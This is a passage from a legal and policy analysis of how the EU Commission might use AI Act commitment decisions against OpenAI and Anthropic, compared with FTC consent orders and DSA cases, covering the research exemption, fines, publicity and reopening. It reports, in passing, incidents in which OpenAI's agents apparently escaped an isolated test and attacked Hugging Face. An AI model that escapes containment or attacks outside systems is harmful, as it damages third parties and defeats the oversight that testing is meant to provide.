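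On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could begin that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That is good evidence that neither company had made a binding commitment, although it doesn't rule out informal discussion of one.

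The Commission might find commitments attractive here for political reasons. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026. A decision that accepted safety measures from two American companies, with no fine and no finding that they broke the law, would be harder to portray as an attack on them.

### The research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Constantin reported that lawyers think this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's two incidents, because both happened during testing. If they are right, the Act has the same gap as California's agreement, which mentions stopping a "release" but not a test.

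Bloomberg's sources suggested that, despite the exemption, the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment even though they occurred during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little purpose if the exemption covered everything before release.

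The companies could answer that Article 55 covers only development risks that persist in a model once it is on the market, such as a dangerous ability it acquired in training. It would then not cover an agent that attacks a website during a test, because the attack harms people before the model is on the market. This reading is plausible, and it would still give the reference to development some meaning.

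The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", which could describe a test that reached Hugging Face's computers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its test to stay isolated, so I expect a court would find this argument weaker than the one about Article 55. The exemption would help a company less if the escaped model was already on sale.

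Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The procedure rules allow a fine within five years of the conduct, which appears to cover July, but a company could object that such a fine is retroactive punishment. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a faulty risk assessment remained in place after August 2. A company that gave misleading answers to the October requests could not make this objection, because misleading the Commission is a separate ground for a fine.

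A commitment could settle the matter without resolving either dispute. A developer can promise to monitor its internal tests even if it is unclear whether the Commission could order it to. But that uncertainty would also give the developer more bargaining power, so the Commission might have to accept weaker terms than it wants.

### Publicity, speed and reopening

| | FTC consent order | DSA commitment decision | AI Act commitment decision |
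|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The complaint and proposed order, normally with 30 days for comments | The parties' names and the main content of the decision | The procedure rules do not require publication |
| Who can impose a fine for a breach | A federal court | The Commission | The Commission, though it may have to prove an infringement of the Act |
| Stated grounds for reopening | Changed facts or law, or the public interest | Changed facts, a breach, or incomplete or misleading information | A breach, incomplete or misleading information, or a significant change in the systemic risk |

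The FTC gives the public more opportunity to influence a settlement than the Commission does. The Commission accepted TikTok's offer two weeks after receiving it, which left little time for outsiders to comment, and the official summary of the decision appeared in October, almost two months later. Under the AI Act the public might see even less. The procedure rules let the Commission ask a company to mark the confidential parts of a decision, which suggests that it expects to publish some decisions, but the rules set no deadline for publication and don't require a summary. Without the text of a commitment, employees and outside researchers could not tell when a developer had broken it.

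The TikTok Lite case took 105 days from opening to decision, according to EEAS's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. For Facebook's first order, the step from published proposal to final order alone took about eight months. But this comparison overstates the Commission's speed, since TikTok had little reason to fight for a program it had already suspended. In the advertising case, the Commission took more than a year to reach preliminary findings, and it accepted TikTok's commitments only after that. A case about how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models would probably also take longer than TikTok Lite, because the facts are technical and the law is disputed. But the companies would gain little from prolonging the talks, because an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year time limit on fines, up to a total of ten years, not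 counting any time the case spends in court.

The AI Act's rules on reopening suit a fast-moving technology fairly well. If a developer's models became much more dangerous after the Commission closed a case, the Commission could reopen it on that ground alone, even if everyone had expected the progress. That expectation would ordinarily defeat a request under the Rufo test. The procedure rules also introduce their list of grounds with "including", so the Commission could try to rely on others.

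Reopening a European case would return the Commission to an open investigation, in which it could accept a better offer, request measures under Article 93 or work towards a fine. The FTC, by contrast, can try to impose new terms on Meta directly by rewriting its order. Under the European procedure rules, a developer also has no formal way to ask for release from a commitment, whereas X could petition the FTC to end its order.
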